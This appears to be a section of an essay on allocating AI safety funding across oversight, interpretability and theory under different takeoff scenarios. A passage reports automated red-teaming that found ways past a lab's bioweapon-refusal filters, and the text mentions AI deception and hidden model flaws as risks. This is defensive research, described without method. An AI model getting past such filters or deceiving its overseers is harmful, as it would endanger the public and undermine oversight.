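A foundation that holds back some money can spend it after learning more, but money spent later usually buys less. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

In the running example, with constant returns, spending on oversight now removes 7.3 points per full budget. Suppose the foundation could learn for certain from a review next year which takeoff was coming. It could then fund oversight or theory to match, removing an average of 9.7 points (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9). Waiting is better if the delay reduces the money's effect by less than about 25%. If the review identified the right takeoff only 80% of the time, the average would be 8.24 points, and waiting would be better only if the delay reduced the effect by less than about 11%.

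Even this assumes the evidence arrives early enough to act on. If a sudden takeoff gave no warning, the reserve would achieve nothing in that scenario and would average at most 7 points, less than spending on oversight now. A reserve is useful when takeoff is gradual, or when signs of a sudden takeoff appear well beforehand. It can't replace early spending on theory as insurance against a takeoff that comes without warning.

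Staged grants let a funder keep some control without leaving a team short of money. Resolution can count on $108 million, and the rest of its grant depends on whether it can use more money, not on whether its research is working or whether theory still deserves the same share of the budget. A funder could add a condition that tests these, such as having outside experts review whether any result has changed how a lab trains its models. It should set the condition in advance and make it hard to satisfy with impressive but irrelevant results.

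### When AI agents do the research

Payoffs can change within a year. Resolution argues that the rapid improvement in coding agents since late 2025 has made automated experiments feasible. Anthropic reports a gain in a related kind of safety work, finding ways past the filters that stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. It compared an automated system with the bounties it offered people for finding such weaknesses between April and September 2026. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days where the bounties had taken weeks or months. A funder who estimated payoffs in 2025 from what human teams could produce should estimate them again.

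The effect on the budget depends on which agendas gain most. Suppose that returns follow the square root, p is 0.7, and agents double the research that each pound buys:

- If only theory gains, its share under the expected-value rule rises from 23% to 38%.
- If only oversight gains, its share rises from 54% to 70%.
- If all three gain equally, the shares stay the same, although the foundation achieves more.

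Automation may favour oversight and other empirical work, because agents make progress most easily when they have a score to improve. But success at getting past today's filters is weak evidence that agents could prevent deception by systems more capable than people. Resolution argues that theory should benefit too, because a proof helps researchers reject false progress. It cites the recent AI result that settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, but concedes that models still lack the best researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. The poor results on TASTE also suggest that models lack this judgement.

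Automation could also increase the expected value lost to insurance. Returns diminish partly because good researchers are scarce, and agents might relieve that shortage. If results grew with funding to the power 0.8 instead of its square root, ensuring equal results in both scenarios would reduce expected value by about 11% instead of 8%. Agents would also add a new shared weakness, since a hidden flaw in one model could spoil every agenda that relied on it for research. Resolution suggests having a model check its work against one from another family, which would help only if the two didn't share the flaw.

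### A procedure for the foundation

1. Ask several people to estimate each agenda's payoff in each scenario, separately. They should count only what the foundation's money would add to other funders' spending, and include possible harm and the value of evidence that alignment is failing.
2. Discard any division that another one beats in every scenario. Repeat this with each person's payoffs, and keep a division that survives under some of them.
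3. For the remaining divisions, work out how much expected value each extra point of protection costs. Choose how much to buy before discussing particular grantees.
4. Write down the assumption that would ruin each grant if it were false. If one assumption appears beside most of the money, move some of it.
5. Keep a reserve only as large as the likely evidence justifies, and don't hold it in shares of AI companies.
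6. Set review dates, and decide now which events would bring a review forward.

The foundation's triggers might look like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The board's best estimate of p falls from 0.7 to 0.5 | Move towards 35% oversight, 23% interpretability and 42% theory |
| Capability jumps without a matching rise in computing power, data or research effort | Review p within a month |
| Theorists produce nothing that a lab can use by an agreed date | Lower theory's payoff after a sudden takeoff and check whether it still provides insurance |
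| Another funder makes a very large grant to one agenda | Recalculate what the next pound adds to each |

Anthropic's roadmap is a useful model for the last step. The company publishes each change to its goals with a date and a reason. In May 2026, for example, it moved the deadline for a security research project from May to September to free resources for more urgent security improvements. Readers can judge whether the change was sensible or the reason was an excuse, which they couldn't do if the company had removed the old deadline without saying so.

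### Signs that a robustness ranking has gone wrong

- A single agenda comes first although the foundation can divide its money, and some mixture beats it in every scenario.
- The winner is steady but poor. An agenda that removed 1 point of risk in every scenario would be perfectly robust at r = 1.
- Several options have unlimited robustness. The requirement is then too low to choose between them, and the board should compare their expected values.
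- Nobody can say what the foundation would do differently if every option missed the requirement.
- The analysis varies p and treats the payoffs as exact. In the running example, a division that seems safe at every p fails if theory arrives too late.
- Options fail in opposite directions, and the winner changes when another defensible estimate of p replaces the first.
- Two parts of a supposedly diversified budget rely on the same model, funder or untested assumption.
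- One plausible new scenario, such as a long stall followed by a jump, overturns the ranking.
- Someone reads a robustness of 0.5 as a 50% chance of success.
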